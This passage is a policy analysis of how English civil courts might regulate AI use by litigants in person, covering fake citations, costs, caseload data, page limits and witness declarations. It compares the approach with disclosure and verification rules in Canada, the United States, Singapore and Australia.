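The final report does not answer this question, which was outside the working group's terms of reference. According to Legal Futures, it recommends that the Civil Justice Council (CJC) and the Civil Procedure Rule Committee (CPRC) consider guidance for litigants in person "as a matter of urgency". The CJC would decide the approach first, according to Carolino, and the CPRC would then revise the new practice direction to match. Until they act, the seller of the slow oven can write his defence with a chatbot, and no civil procedure rule on AI sets out what he must check or disclose.

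### Why the rules for lawyers do not fit

The working group was willing to leave lawyers' arguments free of new AI rules because a lawyer who cites a fake case can lose their career. People without a lawyer have no regulator for a judge to refer them to, and wasted costs orders apply only to lawyers. A judge can still strike out their claim or defence, order them to pay costs or, if they lied deliberately, start contempt proceedings.

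The Civil Procedure Rules (CPR) require him, like every party, to help the court deal with a case justly, and he must sign a statement of truth for the facts in his defence. But that statement doesn't cover the law, so he can honestly sign a defence that describes the oven accurately and then relies on a Court of Appeal judgment that does not exist.

In *Barton v Wright Hassall* (2018), the Supreme Court held that judges may make allowances for litigants in person when managing a case, but will not usually let them comply with a rule less strictly than a lawyer would. Any new rule on AI would therefore bind the seller as strictly as a law firm, so the CPRC should only require things he can do.

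A person without a lawyer can look up whether a case exists, but he may not be able to tell whether it helps him. A judgment on sales talk, for example, might run to 40 pages and depend on a distinction he has never heard of, and he can get advice only from the chatbot that misread it.

A lawyer who stops using AI can do her own research, but the seller may have no other help. *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case* (Rose, 2026) reports that Sir Colin Birss, who became Master of the Rolls on 1 November, made this point to a conference of legal regulators. He thought a real lawyer was far better than a chatbot, but said that many people using chatbots "would never see a real lawyer".

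### How judges have dealt with false citations

People without a lawyer account for 64 of the 100 entries in Matthew Lee's collection of British cases. Judges have mostly treated them gently.

In *Ayinde*, Sharp and Johnson describe an early example from January 2025, *Olsen v Finansiel Stabilitet*, in which litigants in person relied on a summary of a case that did not exist. The High Court judge narrowly decided against contempt proceedings.

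Later that year, in *HMRC v Gunnarsson*, a taxpayer representing himself in a dispute about pandemic support payments cited three tribunal decisions that did not exist. The Upper Tribunal did not think him highly culpable. He had no legal training, did not owe the duties of a professional representative, and might not have realised that the decisions were invented.

The Court of Appeal was similarly understanding in *Re D (A Child)*, a 2025 family case in which a mother without a lawyer had relied on false citations. It accepted that she had not meant to mislead anyone. But it said that every party, with or without a lawyer, has a duty to make sure the cases they cite are genuine and support the point they are making. Checking that a case supports a point is a lot to ask of someone with no legal training.

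Judges are less patient with people who should know better. The former solicitor Bandla lost his grounds of appeal altogether.

In an ordinary civil case, the most likely penalty is a costs order. Suppose the seller's defence cites 24 fake cases, and the bakery's solicitor, who charges £220 an hour, spends ten minutes looking for each. The judge can order the seller to pay £880 for those four hours of work, even if the seller wins the main argument about the oven.

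In small claims, which are generally worth £10,000 or less, the winner can usually recover the cost of a lawyer's time only if the other side behaved unreasonably. Before ordering a litigant to pay that cost, the judge would have to decide whether it was unreasonable to trust a chatbot. It probably isn't for a first mistake that the litigant honestly admits, but it is unreasonable to keep relying on a case after the other side has pointed out that it cannot be found.

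Litigants in person who win may be able to recover what they spent on AI. Rose (2026), in *Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool*, reported in November that a High Court judge allowed this for a £1,488 subscription to an AI legal research tool.

### Is AI bringing more cases to court?

In a lecture at the Old Bailey in February 2026, Sir Geoffrey Vos, Birss's predecessor as Master of the Rolls, said he expected AI to lead to "many more civil claims" (quoted in Tomlinson and Meers, 2026, *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?*). He said that almost every litigant in person and small business now uses AI. The cost and scarcity of lawyers used to limit the number of claims, but a chatbot can now write one for free. Local Government Lawyer's *Courts must prepare for a surge in AI-generated claims* reports that he also thought the courts would need AI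 to cope.

He later suggested it might already be happening. He said AI could turn a tenant's "lengthy ramblings" about a landlord into an orderly claim within minutes, and that the recent rise in county court claims "may be because" people and businesses were using it this way (Legal Futures' *Vos eyes machine-made decisions for property disputes*).

The official figures give that suggestion little support. The county court received 571,250 claims between April and June 2026, 11% more than a year earlier and the most in any quarter since 2009, according to Rose (2026), in *Record number of claims lodged at the county court*. But the Ministry of Justice put the increase down mainly to claims over parking on private land, which parking companies can bring by the thousand each month without ChatGPT. Claims worth less than £500 rose by 21% to 245,000, accounting for roughly three-quarters of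 the increase.

The same statistics show how few people defend claims against them. Of the 368,000 judgments in the quarter, 94% were default judgments, which a claimant normally gets because the defendant did not respond. If AI were helping most defendants answer claims, that percentage should be falling, but one quarter's figure cannot show whether it is.

The evidence from the higher courts fits Vos's theory better. Applications for judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully, rose by 42% in a year to 1,328, and parking cases cannot explain that rise. According to the Law Society Gazette, the senior judiciary's annual report for the year to September 2025 also noted a "marked increase" in applications by litigants in person to the Administrative Court and the King's Bench Division's civil list. But neither source shows who used AI, and legal aid, government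 policy or a single controversial decision can also lead people to go to court.

Waiting times have not yet worsened much either, even if AI is adding to judges' work. The median small claim took 41 weeks to reach trial, 0.7 weeks longer than a year before, while the median for larger claims fell by 6.1 weeks to 55.9 weeks.

US researchers Anand Shah and Joshua Levy ran 1,600 randomly chosen court documents through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. The share it flagged rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in 2026, according to MIT Technology Review's *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026).

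A commentary from Georgetown Law calls AI detection a suspect research method and objects to treating people without lawyers as a burden. The 2023 results weaken the first criticism, because a detector that often mistook human writing for AI should have flagged much more than 1% of that year's documents. The detector may well miss AI text that a person has rewritten, so 18% could be too low. It is harder to tell what the rise means. Some of these people would have sued anyway and used AI only to write better documents, and in those cases AI did not add to the number of lawsuits.

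### Does it help the people who use it?

Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice, told the House of Lords Constitution Committee in June 2026 that many judges found AI-assisted submissions from litigants in person "more helpful, easier to digest" than unaided ones (Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026)). Birss has also said that, in his experience, these documents often explain the case more clearly and make more relevant points.

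Both know what judges are seeing, but neither was reporting a measurement. Carr was passing on what colleagues had told her. Judges also cannot be sure which documents involved AI. They will notice a document with American spelling and a fictitious case, but may assume that a careful person wrote a good one without AI. A document that is easier for a judge to read also does not necessarily get the litigant a better result.

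Almost nobody has measured whether AI helps people without a lawyer to deal with their legal problems. A review covered by Jones (2026), in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*, found that the justice system assesses AI by its operational efficiency instead. Testing how much law a chatbot knows would not show whether it helps people, because its answer also depends on how they ask the question. In a dispute over the sale of a bakery oven, a lawyer might ask whether the stated output of 400 loaves is a term of the contract. The seller is more likely to ask, "Can they sue me because the oven is a bit slow?" He may not mention the figure, because he doesn't know that it matters. A chatbot could therefore do very well in a test written by lawyers and still give him poor advice.

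AI can help people without a lawyer win a case. An Oxford doctoral student with no legal training used it to win a claim against the energy company SSE, which had tried to charge him for a defunct electricity meter (Rose (2026), in *The student who used AI to win his claim against energy giant*). But a doctoral student is probably better than most people at spotting a doubtful answer, and people who lose with a chatbot's help rarely tell reporters about it.

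A clearer legal claim does not always help the people in a dispute. *Family law AI tools "could make conflict worse"* (Hilborne, 2026) describes a report which warned that litigants' AI tools could undermine efforts to calm family disputes. A tool that turns ramblings into a legal claim will do the same with a father's complaints about his former wife, even though the two still have to agree who collects the children. Neighbours arguing over a fence also have to keep dealing with each other, and their cases come under the Civil Procedure Rules (CPR).

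Birss also warned that AI may mask a litigant's lack of mental capacity. A confused letter used to alert a judge that its writer might not be able to conduct a case. If a chatbot tidies up the letter, the judge may not find out until the hearing.

### The litigant's chance and the opponent's bill

The case against discouraging AI is that people who have no lawyer may do worse without it. Birss thought that AI gave them something "better than what they had before", which for many was no help at all. If a warning puts the seller off using his chatbot, he will still have to file a defence, which may be longer and harder to follow than the one AI would have written, and may leave out his best point.

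It would also be hard to justify making the seller, who has the least help, the only person in the room who must declare that he used AI. The bakery's lawyers can draft their claim with AI without saying so. The judge may have used it too, since the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) reports that judges across the courts service now have Microsoft's Copilot.

His opponent still has a serious complaint. A chatbot can produce 24 authorities in less than a minute, but the bakery has to pay for the four hours it takes to look them up. The seller represents himself because he is short of money, so the bakery may never recover what it spent, even with a costs order. Many opponents have no lawyer either, and an ordinary person who receives 80 pages of confidently worded legal argument may give in to a bad claim.

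The judge's time matters to everyone else who is waiting. Canadian judges have found that AI makes the filings of people without lawyers cleaner but also longer, with more to verify (Mach (2026), in *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada's courts*). Susan Griffin, a Canadian appeal judge, warned in October that courts cannot give such filings an "unlimited audience" (Mach (2026), in *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings*). One English litigant in person filed a 300-page skeleton argument this year. A judge who spends an afternoon on a document like that has less time for several other people, some of whom also have no lawyer.

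Excessive length and false authorities cause most of this work. Both problems existed before AI, and a rule can deal with each regardless of who or what wrote the document.

### Comparing the options

| Option | Benefit | Burden on the litigant | Can a court enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain guidance | Prevents honest mistakes | A few minutes' reading | No, but ignoring it makes a costs order easier to justify |
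| AI declaration | Alerts the judge; could produce statistics | Small, but may frighten people | Poorly, since it relies on honesty |
| Duty to check citations | Removes invented cases | Small if he only has to show that the case exists | Yes, if he must supply a link |
| Page limit | Saves reading time for the judge and the opponent | Moderate; he has to choose his points | Easily |
| Court-provided tools | Help people to state a claim properly | Small, except for those who struggle with computers | Only where people must use them |

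Guidance is the cheapest and quickest option. The court should send it with the first papers in every case, because it would do little good on a website that nobody visits. Its most useful point might be that a litigant in person does not normally need to cite cases. In a dispute over a florist's bill of £1,800, for example, the judge already knows contract law and wants to hear the facts, such as when the flowers arrived. People cite cases because they think a legal document is supposed to have them, and a chatbot will readily supply them.

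Requiring people to declare that they used AI would be less useful. As with lawyers, a declaration would tell the judge little if nearly everyone uses AI, and some people would deny using it for fear that the judge would hold it against them. A better reason to ask is to compare the outcomes of people who used AI with those of people who didn't. The Ministry of Justice could do this by adding a yes-or-no question to the claim form and keeping the answer from the judge. The comparison would be rough, because the two groups may differ in other ways, but it would provide more evidence than anyone has now.

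The CPRC could word the duty to check citations so that anyone who cites a judgment must link to it in the National Archives' database and give the number of the paragraph they rely on. The seller could not link to a case that does not exist. A printed copy would be less reliable proof that a case exists, since AI can write a whole judgment as easily as a citation. Some older judgments are not in the database, so the rule would have to accept another recognised source for them. The rule would not stop the seller from misreading a real case, but the paragraph number would let the bakery's solicitor find the mistake in two minutes instead of ten.

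Vos has said that hallucinations are "very likely soon to be things of the past", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Artificial intelligence could become the preferred judge of minor disputes*. That may be true of the best tools, but many people use whichever one is free. If he is right, a duty to supply links would take almost no effort to meet, because the tool could add them.

Birss favours a page limit for litigants in person. He suggested that they might have up to about five pages to explain their case, with as many exhibits as they like, and called the idea "incredibly simple". The Supreme Court, the Court of Appeal and some of the Business and Property Courts already have page limits, and he saw no reason why the lower courts should not have them too. He told the regulators that he proposed to do something about it, which he now has the power to do as Master of the Rolls.

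It is a good idea, partly because it gets litigants to use AI for something AI does well. Birss considers it safe to have AI summarise text the user already knows, and the seller knows his own story better than anyone. The seller could write 20 pages, ask AI to cut them to five, and check that nothing important is missing.

The five-page limit would not replace a duty to supply links, because five pages can hold many fake citations. Litigants could also move their arguments into the exhibits, so the rule would need to restrict exhibits to documents that existed before the case.

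The third weakness is more serious and affects defendants. Under the CPR, a defendant who does not respond to an allegation may be taken to have admitted it. If the bakery's lawyers file 30 pages of particulars, the seller cannot safely answer them in five. The limit should either apply to both sides or let a defendant write as many pages as the claim has. A judge should also be able to extend the limit for someone whose disability makes it hard to be brief.

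Tools provided by the courts would help the most, but would take the longest to introduce. Lord Briggs, now a Supreme Court justice, recommended years ago that an online court should have automated triage for people without lawyers. In a May 2026 speech, he said the triage was meant to help them put a simple grievance into a form that the court and their opponent could understand and answer. He also warned that it would depend on good IT systems and on help for people who find computers difficult.

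A tool like that could ask the florist for the date of the order, the price and the hotel's reason for not paying, and leave no space for invented law. But a court has to stay neutral, so it can't advise her whether the hotel's excuse is weak, which is what she most wants to know. She would probably still ask a chatbot after filling in the court's form.

The CJC could recommend guidance and the duty to supply links within months, since neither needs new technology or much money. A few county courts should pilot the page limit first, to see whether it saves judges time and whether it harms defendants.

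### Would a litigant in person have to sign the witness declaration?

The seller will probably want to give evidence about what he promised. He would then seem to be a "witness of fact" who has to sign the declaration, since Carolino, Legal Futures and Local Government Lawyer mention no exception for parties without a lawyer. But none of the three says that the working group addressed his position directly, so the CJC could still treat him differently.

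The declaration is meant to keep evidence in the witness's own words, and that purpose applies to the man without a lawyer as much as to the bakery's production manager. But the effect on him would be harsher, because she has a solicitor who can interview her and type up what she says. If he has trouble writing and used a chatbot to turn his notes into a statement, he could not truthfully sign the declaration, and he might have no other evidence that he only ever promised "up to 400" loaves.

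It would be wrong to shut out people without a lawyer because they used AI to help write their witness statements. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee (CPRC) could offer an alternative declaration in which they say that they used AI, describe what it did, and confirm that they have read the result and remember the events that way. The judge could then decide how much weight to give the statement after hearing them answer questions. Litigants should also keep their notes, which may be more persuasive than the statement.

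The declaration's reach will also depend on where the CPRC puts it. Most of Part 32 of the CPR, which deals with evidence, does not apply to small claims, where litigants in person are most common. If the CPRC adds the declaration only to PD 32, the practice direction that supplements Part 32, it will not automatically apply to small claims hearings. The new practice direction on AI could cover small claims expressly, but that may be unnecessary because the judge can question a witness before anyone else does, and can ask the witness to put the statement down and say what happened.

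## How do courts in other countries handle AI in court documents?

Courts abroad disagree mainly about whether lawyers should declare that AI helped with their written arguments. Canada's Federal Court and some American courts require this declaration. Singapore's courts and the Federal Court of Australia generally leave lawyers to check their own work, but are more careful about evidence. New South Wales has the strictest rule for witness statements, which must include a declaration that AI did not generate the content.

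In its interim report, the Civil Justice Council took "a very brief look" at these rules and found no consensus. It decided a full review would not be the best use of the working group's limited resources. That was a pity, because comparing courts with different rules is the best available way to test whether declarations work.

### Courts that require lawyers to declare AI use

Canada's Federal Court first required a declaration of AI use in December 2023. *Federal Court issues notice requiring disclosure of use of generative AI*, by the lawyer Sookman, quotes the original wording: "Artificial intelligence (AI) was used to generate content in this document". Sookman saw no convincing reason to require this when a person had properly verified the content.

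The Federal Court's (2024) notice of 7 May 2024 applies to lawyers, parties and interveners (outsiders whom the court allows to take part), and lets them limit the declaration to particular paragraphs. Under a rule like this, the bakery's barrister would have to declare that AI wrote paragraphs 12 to 19 of her skeleton argument, but the declaration would not show whether she had checked them. The notice's stated purpose is only to inform the court and the other parties.

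The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, the federal court for an area that includes Dallas, has a narrower rule. Its *2024 Local Rules Amendments* (2024), in force since 3 September 2024, require a party who used generative AI to prepare a brief (roughly the American equivalent of a skeleton argument) to disclose this on the first page. The judge can then ask which parts involved AI.

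Under the rule, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas quoted it in a later case, a party who files a brief without an AI disclosure certifies that no part of it was prepared using generative AI. This makes the meaning of a missing disclosure clear, but a lawyer who uses AI and forgets the rule will unknowingly make a false certification.

The Texas rule does not cover complaints, the documents that start a claim. A judge decided this when a man without a lawyer sued a credit union, according to Law360's *Texas AI Disclosure Rule Applies To Briefs, Not Complaints, Judge Says* (2024). The man could not have broken the rule even if AI had written his amended complaint.

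Individual American judges can ask for more. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge José Arteaga, in Pennsylvania, ordered anyone who uses generative AI for a document in one of his cases to disclose it, identify the exact portions, name the tool and explain how they used it. They must also certify that every citation to the law or the record is accurate. Chief Judge Scott Palk of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma also requires the tool's name and a certificate of accuracy in his own cases, under his order *Disclosure and Certification Requirements*.

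The certificate is the most useful part of these orders. But when individual judges set the rules, a lawyer with two cases in the same building may have to follow two sets of instructions. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks American court rules on AI, lists 190 entries under "Requires Disclosure and/or Verification" and only five under "Prohibits Use of AI". Disclosure and verification are very different duties, so the total of 190 doesn't show how many courts require a declaration.

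### Courts that separate evidence from argument

Courts in Singapore let people use AI to prepare court documents if they follow the Supreme Court of Singapore's *Guide on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools by Court Users* (2024), which took effect on 1 October 2024. People don't have to declare in advance that they used AI, but the court may ask them to declare that they complied with the guide. The guide also applies in the State Courts, including the small claims tribunals, and in the family courts, according to the Singapore Courts' *Can I use generative AI like ChatGPT to prepare my court documents*.

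Singapore forbids using AI to generate or alter evidence but lets it produce the first draft of a witness statement, according to Pinsent Masons' *Singapore introduces AI court rules*. These uses are hard to separate, because a first draft can itself alter what the witness said, and somebody then has to notice and correct it.

New South Wales avoids that problem by keeping AI out of the drafting. An affidavit or witness statement must state that AI was not used to generate its content. The Supreme Court set out this requirement in Practice Note SC Gen 23, which it released in November 2024 and reissued on 28 January 2025, a few days before it took effect. The District Court's *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) adopts the same text.

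The first version also banned AI-generated content in expert reports unless the court gave permission, according to KordaMentha's *Do no Harman Gen AI* (2024). Practice Source's *Australia* reported that an expert who used AI for an opinion had to explain that use specifically and verify any references. In professional negligence claims, the parties had to raise any use of AI in an expert's report at the first directions hearing, where the judge plans the case.

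Lawyers in New South Wales may use AI for written submissions. If they do, the author must state in the document that they have verified that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant. Because only AI-assisted submissions need this statement, readers can tell from it that the lawyer used AI. Requiring it in all submissions would avoid this.

Lower courts in the state have also adopted the rule, including the Local Court from 12 January 2026, under the Local Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note* (2025). The Supreme Court was reviewing the rule by 9 June 2026, according to the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a list of Australian court rules. The District Court and the Local Court adopted the text together with any later amendments, so they will not need to rewrite their own rules if the Supreme Court changes it.

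The newest of these national and state rules is the Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026). The court published it on 16 April 2026, two days after the CJC's consultation closed. It applies to everyone who appears or files documents, including witnesses and people without a lawyer.

For pleadings and submissions, the Australian note requires people who use AI to check the document, but not to disclose that they used AI unless the court orders it. The person responsible for the document must have confirmed that the authorities exist and support the point they are cited for, that the party can reasonably expect to prove the facts it alleges, and that any chronology is accurate. Because the court can order disclosure, people must be ready to say which AI tool they used, how and why.

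For evidence, disclosure is compulsory in three situations:

- AI summarised or analysed information that a witness relies on for a statement of fact or an opinion.
- AI created images, recordings or other multimedia for the court.
- AI was used in any other way that might reasonably affect whether the evidence is admissible or what use the court makes of it.

The disclosure goes at the start of the document and briefly explains where and how AI was used. Even with a disclosure, a witness's statement must still reflect her own recollection, knowledge or experience.

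### The rules side by side

| Rules | Documents covered | Who must declare what | Is evidence treated differently from argument? | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CJC recommendations (not yet law) | Statements of case, advocacy documents, witness statements and expert reports | Witnesses of fact: AI did not generate or influence the substance. Experts: any AI use that did. Lawyers: nothing | Yes | Existing sanctions |
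| New South Wales | Affidavits, witness statements, submissions and expert reports | Witnesses: AI did not generate the content. Authors of AI-assisted submissions: the citations are real, accurate and relevant | Yes, much more strictly | A false statement in an affidavit is false evidence on oath |
| Federal Court of Australia | Documents filed with or sent to the court, including evidence | Witnesses and experts: AI use in the three situations above. Others: only if the court requires it | Yes | Costs orders and possible professional consequences |
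| Singapore | Court documents generally | Nothing in advance; users may have to declare that they followed the guide | Yes; AI may not generate or alter evidence | Existing rules and conduct codes still apply |
| Northern District of Texas | Briefs, but not complaints | The party filing: generative AI was used, and which parts if the judge asks | The rule is about briefs only | Sanctions |
| Magistrate Judge Arteaga | Every paper filed in his cases | Lawyers and people without one: the AI use, the portions, the tool and how they used it, and that all citations are verified | No | Referral to the state bar, financial penalties or other sanctions |
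| Canada's Federal Court | Material prepared for the litigation and submitted to the court | Lawyers, parties and interveners: AI generated all of the document or particular paragraphs | No | Possible costs order |

### Do lawyers make the declarations?

In Canada, many lawyers and litigants apparently did not comply with the Federal Court's duty to disclose AI use. Ten months after imposing the duty, the court posted YouTube videos in which judges explained how to comply, according to Law360 Canada's *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure*. In June 2025 the court warned that people who ignored its notice on AI might have to pay costs, as Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators* reported. The court's web page *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) directs people to both the notice and a video.

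It is hard to measure how often people fail to declare that they used AI, because a court can count the declarations but can't count the undeclared uses. Suppose a court receives 100 documents with a declaration in a year. If people used AI for 500 documents, 20% of those who should have made a declaration did so, but if they used it for 5,000, only 2% did. To estimate the true rate, the court would need to survey lawyers anonymously or require a random sample of them to explain how they wrote their documents. It is unclear whether any of these courts has tried either.

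Judges can enforce a declaration rule in individual cases. In the clearest example, *Wilson v. Kipp Texas* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas sanctioned a Dallas lawyer for not disclosing that he had used generative AI to prepare his response to a summary judgment motion, a request to decide the case without a trial. The judge also sanctioned him for breaking the federal rule on what lawyers vouch for when they sign a document. Bloomberg Government's *Dallas Attorney Sanctioned For Not Disclosing Generative AI Use* (2025) noted that the case was unusual because it was not about fake citations.

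The other side had still complained about "false AI analysis". If a lawyer's undeclared AI draft is accurate, nobody has a reason to ask how he wrote it, so he will rarely be caught. A declaration rule therefore gives judges another ground for punishing lawyers whose work has already attracted attention, but it probably exposes few other lawyers who break it.

Birmingham Law Society had predicted that declarations would lead to satellite disputes about how lawyers used technology. The Texas rule has led to at least two, one over whether it covers complaints and one over the Dallas lawyer's silence. Two disputes in more than two years would be a small burden for a busy court, though others may have gone unreported. On this evidence, the fear of constant arguments looks exaggerated.

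Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes, in Illinois, required declarations about AI use but withdrew the order almost a year later because he found it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*.

### Have false citations fallen?

In July 2025, American lawyers were still getting into trouble for fake citations while judges issued new orders on AI (Martinson, 2025, *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist*). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, in a standing order reminding people of its disclosure rule, quoted a warning that AI-generated material was putting "significant strain on the judicial system". The Eastern District of Texas planned to strengthen its AI rule from December 2025, after seeing "an increasing number" of filings with unchecked AI output (Snell & Wilmer,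 *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*).

None of this proves that declarations failed. Lawyers and litigants were using AI more each year, so there might have been even more false citations without the rules. Judges and opponents were also looking harder for false citations, and a declaration gives them a reason to look, so the number of known cases could rise even as the real number falls.

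A better test would compare the Northern District of Texas with a similar district that had no declaration rule. Researchers could take random samples of briefs from before and after September 2024, check every citation and count the false ones per thousand briefs. It is unclear whether anyone has done this. Without such a study, neither supporters nor opponents of declarations can say how they affect the number of false citations.

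Several recent American rules require checks on court filings. Connecticut's state judges now require lawyers and people representing themselves to independently verify AI-produced citations and evidence, and may end the case of anyone who doesn't, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. In November 2026 a federal appeals court made human review compulsory for filings that use AI (Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). California lawyers will have to verify citations personally from January 2027, under the law described in Arnold & Porter's *California's New AI Law* (2026).

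More courts are also requiring declarations of AI use. In October 2026, a county court near Atlanta began requiring disclaimers on motions written with AI, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers* (2026). The court acted after AI was used to draft motions in a murder case and a prosecutor was banned from Georgia's Supreme Court.

A duty to check is not a proven remedy either, since the lawyers in *Ayinde* already had one. Its advantage is that a judge can test compliance by looking up the citations, without finding out what software the lawyer used.

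### Which rules are closest to the CJC's?

For witnesses of fact, the CJC's proposal most resembles the New South Wales rule. Both call for a statement in the witness's document that AI was not used to produce its content. But the New South Wales statement covers only whether AI generated the content, while the October wording, quoted by Legal Futures, also covers whether AI "influenced" it. The CJC's February proposal was therefore closer to the New South Wales rule than its final one.

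The difference matters if the production manager reads an AI summary of the oven's maintenance log before her interview, then describes the first run in her own words. In New South Wales she could probably make the required statement, because AI did not generate what she said, but in England and Wales she would have to work out whether the summary had influenced her.

Under the Australian federal note, she would disclose the summary if she relied on it. It would be enough to write, "Before making this statement I read a summary of the maintenance log, which my solicitor had produced with AI." The seller's barrister could then ask for the log and question her about it. This is better than a declaration she may be unable to sign, because the court gets her evidence and a warning about it. The third situation in the note, covering anything that might reasonably affect the use of the evidence,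 is also vague. But lawyers are used to predicting what a judge will care about, and the first two are specific enough for most witnesses to understand.

The Civil Procedure Rule Committee (CPRC) could combine the two approaches by requiring witnesses to confirm that AI did not write their account, as in New South Wales, and to disclose any AI summaries or analysis they relied on, as in the Australian federal court. Before settling the wording, the committee should find out what the New South Wales review concluded. The court there has had its rule since February 2025, so it should know whether witnesses have had trouble giving this confirmation.

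On experts, the CJC's scheme is closer to the Australian federal note, which allows experts to use AI for analysis if they disclose it. This approach is better than that of some American orders. Arteaga's order applies to lawyers and unrepresented parties who use AI, so on its wording it would not have covered the expert in *Kohls v Ellison*, who used AI himself.

The Australian federal note is also the closest match to the CJC's approach to statements of case and skeleton arguments, followed by Singapore's guide. Like the CJC's report, both rely on the person responsible for the document and do not require a routine declaration of AI use. Canada's experience supports the CJC's decision to reject such a declaration, since a court that makes declarations compulsory may then have to spend time persuading people to make them.

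But there is little record of how well rules work when they require declarations about AI use for evidence but not for legal argument. The Australian note had been in force for less than eight months by early December 2026, and Singapore does not require witnesses to make a declaration in advance. Most known compliance problems also come from lawyers' filings. Witnesses might comply more often, because their solicitors explain the form and they may be cross-examined about it, or less often, because they have never seen the rule before.

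The Australian court plans to use the information from its AI disclosures when it reviews the note. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice to the Profession* (2026) also proposed a symposium on how AI is working in its cases. The CPRC could go further, with little extra work, by having courts record how many witnesses cannot sign the declaration, and why. A high number would suggest either that solicitors are using AI to write evidence or that the word "influenced" covers too many harmless uses, and the recorded reasons would show which explanation is right.
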